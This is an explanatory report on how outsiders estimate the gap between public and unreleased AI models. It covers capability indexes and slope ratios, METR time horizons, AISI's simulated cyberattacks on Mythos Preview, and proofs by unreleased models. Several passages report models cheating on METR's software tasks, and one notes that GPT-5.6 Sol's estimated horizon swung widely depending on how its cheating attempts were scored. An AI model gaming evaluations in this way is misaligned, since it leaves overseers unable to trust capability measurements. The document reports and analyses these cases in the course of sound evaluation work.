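Averaging the scores would not work because developers drop old benchmarks as they become saturated and adopt harder ones, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have hardly any tests in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) proposed a way round this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Some of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and others at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work.

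They start from a simple idea. If a test is far too hard for a model, the model scores about 0%. If the test is far too easy, it scores about 100%. In between, the score rises with ability. A smooth S-shaped curve called the logistic function behaves in this way, so they assume that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the benchmark's slope. Capability and difficulty are on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope describes how quickly scores rise around that point, which depends on how varied the tasks are. If they are all about equally hard, a slightly better model suddenly solves most of them, and the slope is steep.

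An example with invented numbers shows how this links models that took different tests. Suppose tests A and B both have a slope of 1, and test A has a difficulty of 0. Model P scores 73% on test A. The curve gives 73% when capability is 1 unit above difficulty, so P has a capability of 1. P scores 27% on test B, which the curve gives when capability is 1 unit below difficulty, so test B has a difficulty of 2. A newer model, Q, takes only test B and scores 73%, so Q has a capability of 3, which is 2 units above P's. The formula predicts that Q would score 95% on test A.

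Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes in advance, and the scores are noisy. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the known scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

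The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, because the formula uses only the difference between the two. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change them either. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best available models improved by about 0.55 a year. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a regularly updated version with more convenient numbers.

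The index is fairly robust for such a simple measure. When Ho and colleagues refitted it on 100 random selections of benchmarks, the yearly rate mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64. They also looked for signs that developers tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. Models scored slightly higher (0.12 units) on those benchmarks than on others, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size.

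The capability index's main simplification is using one number for all of a model's abilities. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests recognising places from images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. The choice of benchmarks therefore favours some developers over others.

### Why a score near 100% says little

The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. Solving the formula for capability gives

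*C* = *D* + (1/*a*) × ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

where *s* is the score as a fraction and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that a benchmark has a slope of 1 and that errors in the test make any score uncertain by one point either way. A score of 50% could then be anything from 49% to 51%, which fixes capability to within a band 0.08 units wide. A score of 98% could be anything from 97% to 99%, and the band is 1.12 units wide, fourteen times as much. For a score of exactly 100% the formula gives an infinite capability, and only the penalty on extreme values and the model's results on other tests keep the estimate finite.

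Mistakes in the benchmark make this worse. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 98%, and the formula counts the missing points as a lack of ability. The same problem exists at the bottom of the curve, where Ho and colleagues think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because hardly any model does well on them yet.

A capability index can't measure a model precisely if it has almost no tests at that model's level, however many easier tests it includes. This affects the strongest unreleased model most, because developers and researchers designed most existing tests for weaker models. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, and that few were hard enough to pin its score down.

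### Anthropic's index and the slope ratio

The Anthropic ECI, or AECI, uses the same method with different data. The data covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Outsiders can use the method, but they can't reproduce the scores without the internal benchmarks. AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores because few models have been scored on both Anthropic's benchmarks and the public ones.

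Private tests are useful because their answers are less likely to be in the training data, but they also let the developer decide what counts as capability. Anthropic used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, and said its greatest uncertainty was that another reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. This is less of a problem when Anthropic compares two Claude models than when it compares Claude with a rival, because a bias towards Claude's strengths affects both Claude models' scores. The comparison can still be skewed, since the new model may have improved most in the areas Anthropic tests most.

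To find out whether progress had sped up, Anthropic plotted the score of each of its models that set a new record against time, using the model's highest-scoring configuration. It then chose a breakpoint, fitted one straight line before it and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that progress became twice as fast. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

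An invented example shows how one set of data can give such a wide range. A developer finishes a model every six months, and the models score 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120, a steady gain of 10 points a year. Three months after the fifth model, it finishes one that scores 127.5, which is 5 points above that trend. To keep the arithmetic easy, the later line runs straight from the breakpoint to the newest model.

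| Breakpoint | Time to the newest model | Gain | Later rate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model scoring 120 | 3 months | 7.5 points | 30 points a year | 3.0 |
| Model scoring 115 | 9 months | 12.5 points | 16.7 points a year | 1.7 |
| Model scoring 110 | 15 months | 17.5 points | 14 points a year | 1.4 |

The new model is equally good in all three rows. If it is *g* points above the old line, the old rate is *r* points a year and the later period lasts *w* years, the ratio is 1 + *g*/(*r* × *w*). A later breakpoint makes *w* smaller and the ratio larger. An analyst can therefore get almost any ratio above 1 from a single above-trend model by choosing the breakpoint.

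So the slope ratio is a poor summary of one new model. The distance above the old line, *g*, is better because it doesn't depend on where the later period begins. Anthropic ran further checks, such as removing groups of benchmarks and refitting the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to see whether every new model had seemed like a break at the time. It presents the benchmark removals as confirming that the ratio was relatively stable, but says in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. The direction of the bend was apparently more stable than its size.

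Looking for bends also produces false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated years of progress with no acceleration and ran their own test, which looks for the best breakpoint and reports any ratio above 2. It still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Anthropic's test is not identical, so its error rate may be different. But Anthropic had few data points, and it placed the breakpoints just before a model it already knew was unusually strong.

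### Five months ahead, or eight months in two

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, it reported how far models were from the trend line, as well as ratios. Anthropic fitted the line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and found a trend of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line, within the normal error, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it.

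Dividing a model's lead in points by the trend's yearly rise gives its lead in time. Opus 4.7 was 1.0/13.6 of a year ahead of the trend, or a little under a month. Mythos Preview was 5.8/13.6 of a year ahead, or about five months. The rate is uncertain. In the chart published with Mythos Preview, the earlier lines rose by about 15.5 points a year, and at that rate 5.8 points would equal four and a half months.

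Some commentators calculated that Mythos Preview represented over eight months of progress in two. They multiplied the highest ratio, 4.3, by the two months between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which gives 8.6 months. That figure measures progress since Opus 4.6, whereas "five months ahead" measures distance from the trend. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, a model released two months later and five months ahead of the trend represents about seven months of progress. The comparable figures are therefore seven months and 8.6, and the larger one depends on the most favourable of three breakpoints.

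Both figures use the model's announcement date, although Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks earlier. Dating the model from then would add about 1.6 points to its distance above the line, or six weeks to its lead. But other models also spent time inside the company before release, so the correction would be justified only if this model's wait was unusually long.

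The same figures can be used to estimate the capability gap. When Opus 4.7 went on sale, the line had risen by another 0.3 points since the Mythos Preview announcement, so the public flagship was about 4.5 points behind the unreleased model, or four months of progress at the old rate. In the system card for the next public model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic recalculated the scores on a smaller set of 11 evaluations and got 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview, a gap of 4.2 points. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, which narrowed the gap to 2.8 points, or two and a half months.

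The margins of error are large compared with gaps of this size. Anthropic later gave Mythos Preview's best snapshot a score of 158.91, with a 95% range from 156.19 to 162.84. It calculated the range by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The range reflects uncertainty from the choice of existing tests, but not from the shortage of harder ones.

An obvious explanation for the gap is that Mythos Preview was a bigger model. The blogger thezvi argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the position of Opus 4.7, "almost exactly on the line", supports this, because it suggests Anthropic got the usual improvement from a model of the usual size and something extra from a larger one. The leaked draft's claim that Mythos Preview belonged to a new and larger tier is consistent with this. But Opus 4.7 may also have been on the line because it lacked some new technique that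 Anthropic used in Mythos Preview, so its score can't show whether size or method caused the gap.

Mythos 5, which followed in June, was a better test of whether progress had sped up. If Mythos Preview had started an acceleration, Mythos 5 should have been even further above the old trend line. Anthropic scored it at 161.29, about as far above the line as Mythos Preview had been. That was a gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks, close to the 2.3 expected at the old rate of 13.6 points a year. Anthropic interpreted this as the old trend continuing, "simply shifted up" by the one jump.

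If that is right, Mythos Preview was almost literally a step change, a sudden rise in level with no lasting change in slope. But the match is closer than the data can support. The ranges for the two models mostly overlap, and the index is too imprecise to show whether the nine weeks brought twice the usual progress or none.

### Did AI cause the jump?

Anthropic also uses the index to check that AI is not speeding up the company's research past the threshold in its policy. If overall progress has not sped up, AI can't be speeding it up much. With Mythos Preview, overall progress apparently had sped up, so Anthropic gave four other reasons for concluding that AI's contribution was below the threshold.

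Anthropic's most direct argument is that people made the advances. It interviewed the staff involved and concluded that the AI models of the time had not significantly helped them make the gains it could identify. It would not describe the advances, because they are valuable research secrets, and admitted that this was the argument it was "least able to substantiate publicly". It gave some outside reviewers more detail.

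The claim is plausible, since new methods have sped up progress before. Using public data, Ho and colleagues found that progress accelerated by a factor of 1.95 in 2024. They attribute the unexpectedly fast improvement after September of that year to reasoning models, a human invention. But the people Anthropic interviewed were describing their own achievements, and AI can help write the code and run the experiments that make an entirely human idea work. The claim also covers only "the gains we can identify", and Anthropic did not say how many of the 5.8 points those gains account for.

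Anthropic also argues that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend could not show that Mythos Preview itself was speeding up research. This is correct, but the earlier models could still have caused the bend. If they did, that would be more worrying, because a stronger model was about to take over their work.

The third argument is about how much research speeds up when researchers become more productive. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast, because testing ideas also takes computing power, which is limited. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain that staff reported.

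Suppose that the speed of progress equals productivity raised to some fixed power, whose value is uncertain. If it takes a 40-fold rise in productivity to double the speed, the power is about 0.19, and a fourfold rise makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. If the power is 0.4, a fourfold rise makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and a rise of less than sixfold doubles the speed. Whether Anthropic was far from its threshold or close to it therefore depends on modest differences in how strongly computing power is assumed to limit research.

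Anthropic also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. In each case the contribution was real, but smaller than it first seemed or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The follow-up is useful evidence against excited anecdotes, but Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only claims of success. It would therefore have missed contributions that nobody noticed or that staff took for granted.

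Anthropic presents these as four independent reasons to think that AI did not cause the bend, but only the first addresses the cause. The productivity survey and the follow-up of early claims both concern what Mythos Preview did once it existed, so they are evidence about how quickly later models improved. The same is true of the result for Mythos 5, the first record-setting model that Mythos Preview could have helped to build, which showed no further acceleration. In September, Anthropic again judged that the contribution of its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to the speed of its research was in line with current trends. The case that the original jump had human causes still depends mostly on interviews that outsiders can't read.

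### Whether the points are equal

All of these calculations assume that a point at the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down. The writer Gregory Lewis objects that no scale of capability has equal units. Nobody has shown, for example, that going from 150 to 155 on an index is as much improvement as going from 155 to 160.

The arbitrary zero and unit don't affect the ratio of the two slopes. If someone multiplies every score by 3 and adds 20, both slopes triple and their ratio stays the same. But the ratio can be misleading if the scale should be stretched more in some places than in others. Suppose a model scores 100, 110 and 120 in successive years (invented numbers again). Progress is steady if the two steps are equally large, but it has doubled in speed if the second is really twice as large as the first. We can't tell from the scores alone which description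 is right.

The logistic curve defines which score gains count as equal. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 95% to 98%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. On that line the first rise is nearly eight times as large as the second, yet it predicted the scores about as well as the curve. The data therefore give little reason to prefer one set of units to the other.

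The index can also disagree with users' impressions. When Ho and colleagues included older models, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.0, although many users had found the earlier step more impressive. Sparse data on early models may partly explain the mismatch. They also compared the index with a more familiar measure, the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. The two are closely related, and each year of progress at the usual rate makes the tasks about 7.6 times as long. But task length has the same problem of interpretation, because going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks may not be the same improvement as going from one-week tasks to eight-week tasks.

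Lewis's objection applies most strongly to the slope ratio, which compares a rate at the top of the scale with a rate lower down. The ratio is meaningful only if the units are the same in both places. An uneven scale could turn a ratio of 2 into 1 or 4.

Stretching a scale unevenly doesn't change the order of the models' scores. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and released Opus 4.7 only nine days apart, and a smooth trend over time can't pass through two clearly different scores so close together, however the scale is stretched. So if Opus 4.7 was on the trend, Mythos Preview was above it.

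The five-month estimate is easier to defend than a lead in points, because months are equal units and points may not be. But no earlier Claude model had scored as high as Mythos Preview, so Anthropic had to extend its line beyond the models it was fitted to. The estimate therefore assumes that the size of a point stays the same at those higher scores.

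## Tests by outsiders who were given early access

Anthropic's capability index depends on tests that the company mostly chose and ran itself. A few outside organisations could use Mythos Preview while the public could not, and two of them published results comparable with those of public models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tested Mythos Preview on software tasks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested it on simulated cyberattacks. METR's estimate and AISI's first results came from a weaker version than the one Anthropic's partners were using, which confused the debate about the model for weeks.

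### METR's estimate of at least 16 hours

METR rates a model by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so the horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. The model attempts each task six times. METR checks the results for cheating and fits the same S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, with the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty and the logarithm of the time horizon as the model's capability. Epoch infers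 difficulty from the models' scores instead of from human completion times.

GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, is about 2 hours 17 minutes. That chance is an average across tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, with an estimate of at least 16 hours and a reported interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It labelled the model "early" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR's policy is to publish an estimate once a model is public, so it apparently counted an announced preview as public.

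The nearest comparison is Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Mythos Preview's interval falls entirely within that range, so the two estimates alone can't show that the unreleased model was better. But both models attempted largely the same tasks, so comparing their results task by task would distinguish them better than the intervals suggest.

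On 8 May, METR had no time-horizon estimate for Anthropic's flagship, Opus 4.7, or for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Outsiders therefore could not use time horizons to measure the capability gap directly.

### Why time horizons fail at the top

To find the point at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually fails. The task set METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more.

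One or two more successes on those few tasks can change the estimate greatly. Suppose a test has ten 8-hour tasks and ten 16-hour tasks, and a model completes eight of the 8-hour ones. If it also completes six of the 16-hour tasks, a curve through the two results crosses 50% at about 21 hours. If it completes seven, the curve crosses 50% at about 48 hours. If it completes eight, the curve is flat and never reaches 50%. METR's shorter tasks make the real curve less sensitive to individual results, but they can't show where a very strong model starts to fail.

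The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain, because METR more often has to guess how long a person would take. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to include this uncertainty. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, a horizon would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking account of people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all the tasks look longer raises all the horizons together, so it mostly cancels out when two models are compared. The ratio between a flagship's horizon and an unreleased model's is therefore more reliable than either figure, provided that METR has enough hard tasks to measure both.

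Even an accurate ratio between two models' time horizons can misrepresent the gap in their ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are nearly as easy for a model as tasks that take people 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller gain than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly evenly with the logarithm of the time people need. The correction therefore matters more for the history of the trend than for a comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

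Cheating can make the measure unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust.

In November, METR extended its tests to include more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe evaluations of public models and conclude that abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling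 roughly every 3.6 months.

That rate allows a rough check on Mythos Preview. From a horizon of exactly 16 hours in early April, the trend would reach 40 hours about 4.8 months later, at the end of August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. By this comparison, the early version of Mythos Preview looks ordinary for its date, but 16 hours was only a lower bound and METR had changed the tasks in between.

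Longer tasks don't help measure work that a program cannot grade. In one of the new tests, METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Since none of the designs was judged useful, the bar was presumably lower than that. Models are improving at this kind of work too, but nobody can convert such grades into months of progress, and a large gap in judgement between a flagship and an unreleased model might hardly affect their time horizons.

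### The UK institute's simulated attacks

AISI uses two kinds of cyber test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a single target. In cyber ranges, it has to carry out a long series of steps across a simulated network. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

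The range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16.

Being the first to finish makes the advance sound larger than it was. The blog post *How good is Mythos?*, from May 2026, points out that Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt. The average number of steps is the better comparison between models because it uses all ten attempts and counts partial progress.

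Mythos Preview did not complete the second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network rather than the industrial equipment, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking such equipment.

AISI also cautioned that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Scores were still rising when the token budget ran out, so the model could probably get past 22 steps with a larger budget.

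On 13 May AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had completed Cooling Tower before, including the earlier version of Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much on The Last Ones about 18% of the time. On Cooling Tower, it would do so about 11% of the time, assuming the earlier version succeeded in none of its ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, both leads would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The newer version was therefore probably better, though the tests give only a vague idea of how much.

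### One name, two snapshots

AISI's two reports differed because AISI tested a different snapshot of Mythos for each. The April report called the weaker snapshot simply "Claude Mythos Preview". Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing already had the better one on 7 April, but Shah wrote a month after the launch that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities" since then.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separated the results for the early snapshot from those for the Glasswing snapshot and combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of Epoch's ECI method. It found the Glasswing snapshot about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The early snapshot was very close to GPT-5.5.

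A month before, the author of *How good is Mythos?* had asked almost the same question and reached the opposite answer.

| | *How good is Mythos?* (May) | Epoch AI (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's lead over the cyber trend | 0.75 months; 2.6 at the optimistic end | 7 months; 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5's lead | 1.36 months; 4.8 at the optimistic end | 3 months; 1 to 5 |
| Snapshot in AISI's attack simulations | Early | Glasswing |
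| View of CyberGym | Good test, not saturated | Essentially saturated |
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Not used | Used |

The May analysis relied on AISI's first results, a Microsoft test of cyber defence and CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. The results from AISI and Microsoft were for the early snapshot. That snapshot had finished The Last Ones three times and GPT-5.5 had finished it twice, and they averaged almost the same number of steps. The author was right that the snapshot and GPT-5.5 were about equal, but Anthropic's partners were using a better model.

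Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, which the May post treated as the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch thinks both models were near the highest realistic score. About 5% of the flaws have descriptions too vague to identify them. The instructions also don't make it very clear that a model must trigger the particular flaw described. Leading models can crash the program through some flaw at least 95% of the time, so many of the remaining failures may come from misunderstanding the task. If so, even a model that was much better at hacking would hardly score higher.

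Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from two harder tests of exploit writing that Epoch was able to use, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Most of the rest comes from AISI's ranges and an Anthropic test on smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency). The lead depends on a handful of tests, which is one reason the interval is so wide.

Epoch also had to estimate or leave out some data. It read several scores off published charts. It assumed that only 65% of ExploitGym's flaws could be exploited in the required way, based on a private estimate of 60–70% from the benchmark's creators. Assuming any share of 50% or more gave similar results. Epoch left out Cooling Tower, the range on which the Glasswing snapshot had most clearly beaten every other model, because AISI had not published an average number of steps for it. These choices probably don't reverse the result, but the estimate of "about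 7 months" is much less exact than it sounds.

The index mostly measures how well a model can exploit a flaw that somebody has already described. Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws, because the model's users had also spent far more looking for them.

CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular, measures the gap between Anthropic's flagship and its best unreleased model more directly than a lead over the trend does. Anthropic reported scores of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8, its last flagship before Fable 5. Some of that difference may be deliberate, since Anthropic had already tried to limit the cyber skills of Opus 4.7.

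The choice of trend also matters outside cybersecurity. The May post used Anthropic's published scores and Epoch's public code to estimate that Mythos Preview was about one month ahead of the best models from all developers in general ability, or two months with a different set of tests. On Anthropic's own index, the post estimated a lead of five to seven months, but only over the trend in earlier Claude models. Both estimates can be right if other developers had been ahead of Anthropic, so that part of the jump was catching up. Customers who could already buy GPT-5.5 were missing less than the comparison with Opus suggests.

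The May post's estimates also date Mythos Preview from its announcement but the other models from general availability. Its author acknowledges that this favors Mythos Preview, since many models are available to a few companies for weeks before they go on sale.

### The terms of access

A test before release can show that a model is able to do something. If Mythos Preview finishes The Last Ones three times, it can do so regardless of later disputes about benchmarks. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might succeed with a larger budget or better tools, or a later snapshot might succeed.

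The developer usually decides who gets to run such tests, and therefore which abilities outsiders measure. Most of the published outside results for Mythos Preview were about cybersecurity, the subject of Anthropic's announcement. Some testers also had a business interest. XBOW, a security company with access, published results from its private benchmark, but Epoch could not confirm the details of how XBOW had run it. AISI and METR are more independent, and had already tested many other models on the same tasks.

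Testers with early access also tend to get an early snapshot of the model, which the developer may keep improving during testing. Their results will therefore often understate the capabilities of the model that others eventually use. Testers can prevent much of this confusion by naming the snapshot, as METR did by adding "early" to its chart.

Outside testers also have little time. METR says a full time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, although the roughly one thousand runs could in theory finish in about a day. Testers have to set up access controls, choose a scaffold, restart broken runs and have people check for cheating. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1, barely enough for the full procedure, and ran only a few tests. It based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an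 interview with a staff member.

Safeguards also affect the results, because a tester learns little about a model's skill at an attack task if the model refuses it. AISI's April report gives the token budgets but does not specify which safeguards were active. Testing a dangerous skill with safeguards off is the right way to measure the capability gap, while testing with them on better shows what a customer could do. Seeing a model's reasoning also helps testers, because it can show whether the model solved a problem or found a way round it. Anthropic let METR see the reasoning of Mythos 5.1.

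Anthropic has continued to give METR access to models before launch. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR considered the results consistent with roughly on-trend progress. Mythos 5 generally beat Mythos Preview, but METR again compared it with the early snapshot, so some of the improvement may already have been present in the version Glasswing's members were using.

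The tests of Opus 5.5 in September resembled those of Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) again had ten business days, and used five tasks. METR received no payment for assessing Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 or the later Mythos 5.2. For each model, METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR could refuse to approve text it thought false, but readers can't see what Anthropic changed. METR discloses this arrangement at the top of each summary.

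The summary for Mythos 5.2 includes the most useful outside comparison so far between an unreleased model and a public one. On 23 September, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" (tasks whose results can be checked). This judgement became public almost seven weeks later, on 9 November. METR based it mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, so it is only partly independent of the company's own account.

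METR had again tested an early snapshot, which it calls "Model 3 Early" in a separate assessment. METR had much more internal information for that assessment, which Anthropic redacted heavily (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

All four of these later tests happened because Anthropic was preparing to launch a model. A developer that does not plan to launch a model has no such reason to invite testers. The public learned of OpenAI's internal research prototype, for example, because of a security incident. The US government examined Astra before its release but did not publish test results that outsiders could compare with AISI's or METR's.

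## Proofs and software flaws found by unreleased models

Mathematicians can check an unreleased model's proofs without using the model, and an engineer who receives a report of a software flaw can confirm it by making the program fail. But a correct proof is evidence of a capability gap only if the public flagship could not have found it too, which checking the proof doesn't show. Outsiders also need to know how many problems the model failed to solve, how much computing power it used and how much people helped.

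### From the olympiad to research problems

In July 2025, OpenAI's olympiad model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and scored 35 points out of 42. According to an announcement by Alexander Wei of OpenAI, quoted by Willison, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI chose the three former olympiad medallists who independently graded each proof, so the score is not official.

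Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, all public models, fell short of a bronze medal on the same problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. The gap on this kind of problem was therefore large, but some of it may have come from thinking time. Sheryl Hsu, a member of the olympiad team, told Scientific American that letting the model think for hours brought "surprising gains". The Decoder reports that critics complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the costs. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how many points o3 would have gained from the same thinking time.

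In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems. Eleven mathematicians had taken the problems from their own unpublished work and given AI systems a week to solve them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI first thought six of its ten attempts were right. After reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, it withdrew one and said at least five had a high chance of being correct.

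OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the help the model received. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising. They asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented, and they used ChatGPT to check and format the work. For some problems, they picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation, so the results reflect both the model's ability and the help it received.

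The model was also still in training. It solved two of the problems at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training went on. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, described watching it "get tangibly smarter day by day". Some of that improvement may have come from the extra attempts, but an outsider's measurement of the gap at the start of that week could have been out of date by the end.

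In May, another unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) announced the result as a milestone. OpenAI had run the general-purpose model on "a collection of Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Mathematicians had reason to be wary because OpenAI had faced a backlash the previous October over its researchers' claims of GPT-5 breakthroughs.

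### What a machine-checked proof settles

The ten Astra results of August 2026 were on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. One gives new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in many dimensions. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. An author writes every step of a proof as code, and a program checks that each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. The author can mark an unproved step with "sorry", which lets the rest of the code run. Quartz (2026) reports that the Astra code contains no "sorry", so all ten proofs are complete.

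People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one the author says it is. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, makes this point about a later proof. Checking the theorem's statement is a much smaller job than checking every step of the argument, which in Astra's case filled a 249-page manuscript. A Lean check also can't settle disputes about conduct. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), the mathematician Fournier-Facio argues that OpenAI should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. OpenAI replied that it was, and promised small updates to the paper.

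Checking a proof in Lean removes almost all doubt about whether it is correct, but provides no evidence about the gap between the public and unreleased models. The code would pass the same checks if a public model had written it on the first attempt, or if the unreleased model had needed a thousand attempts.

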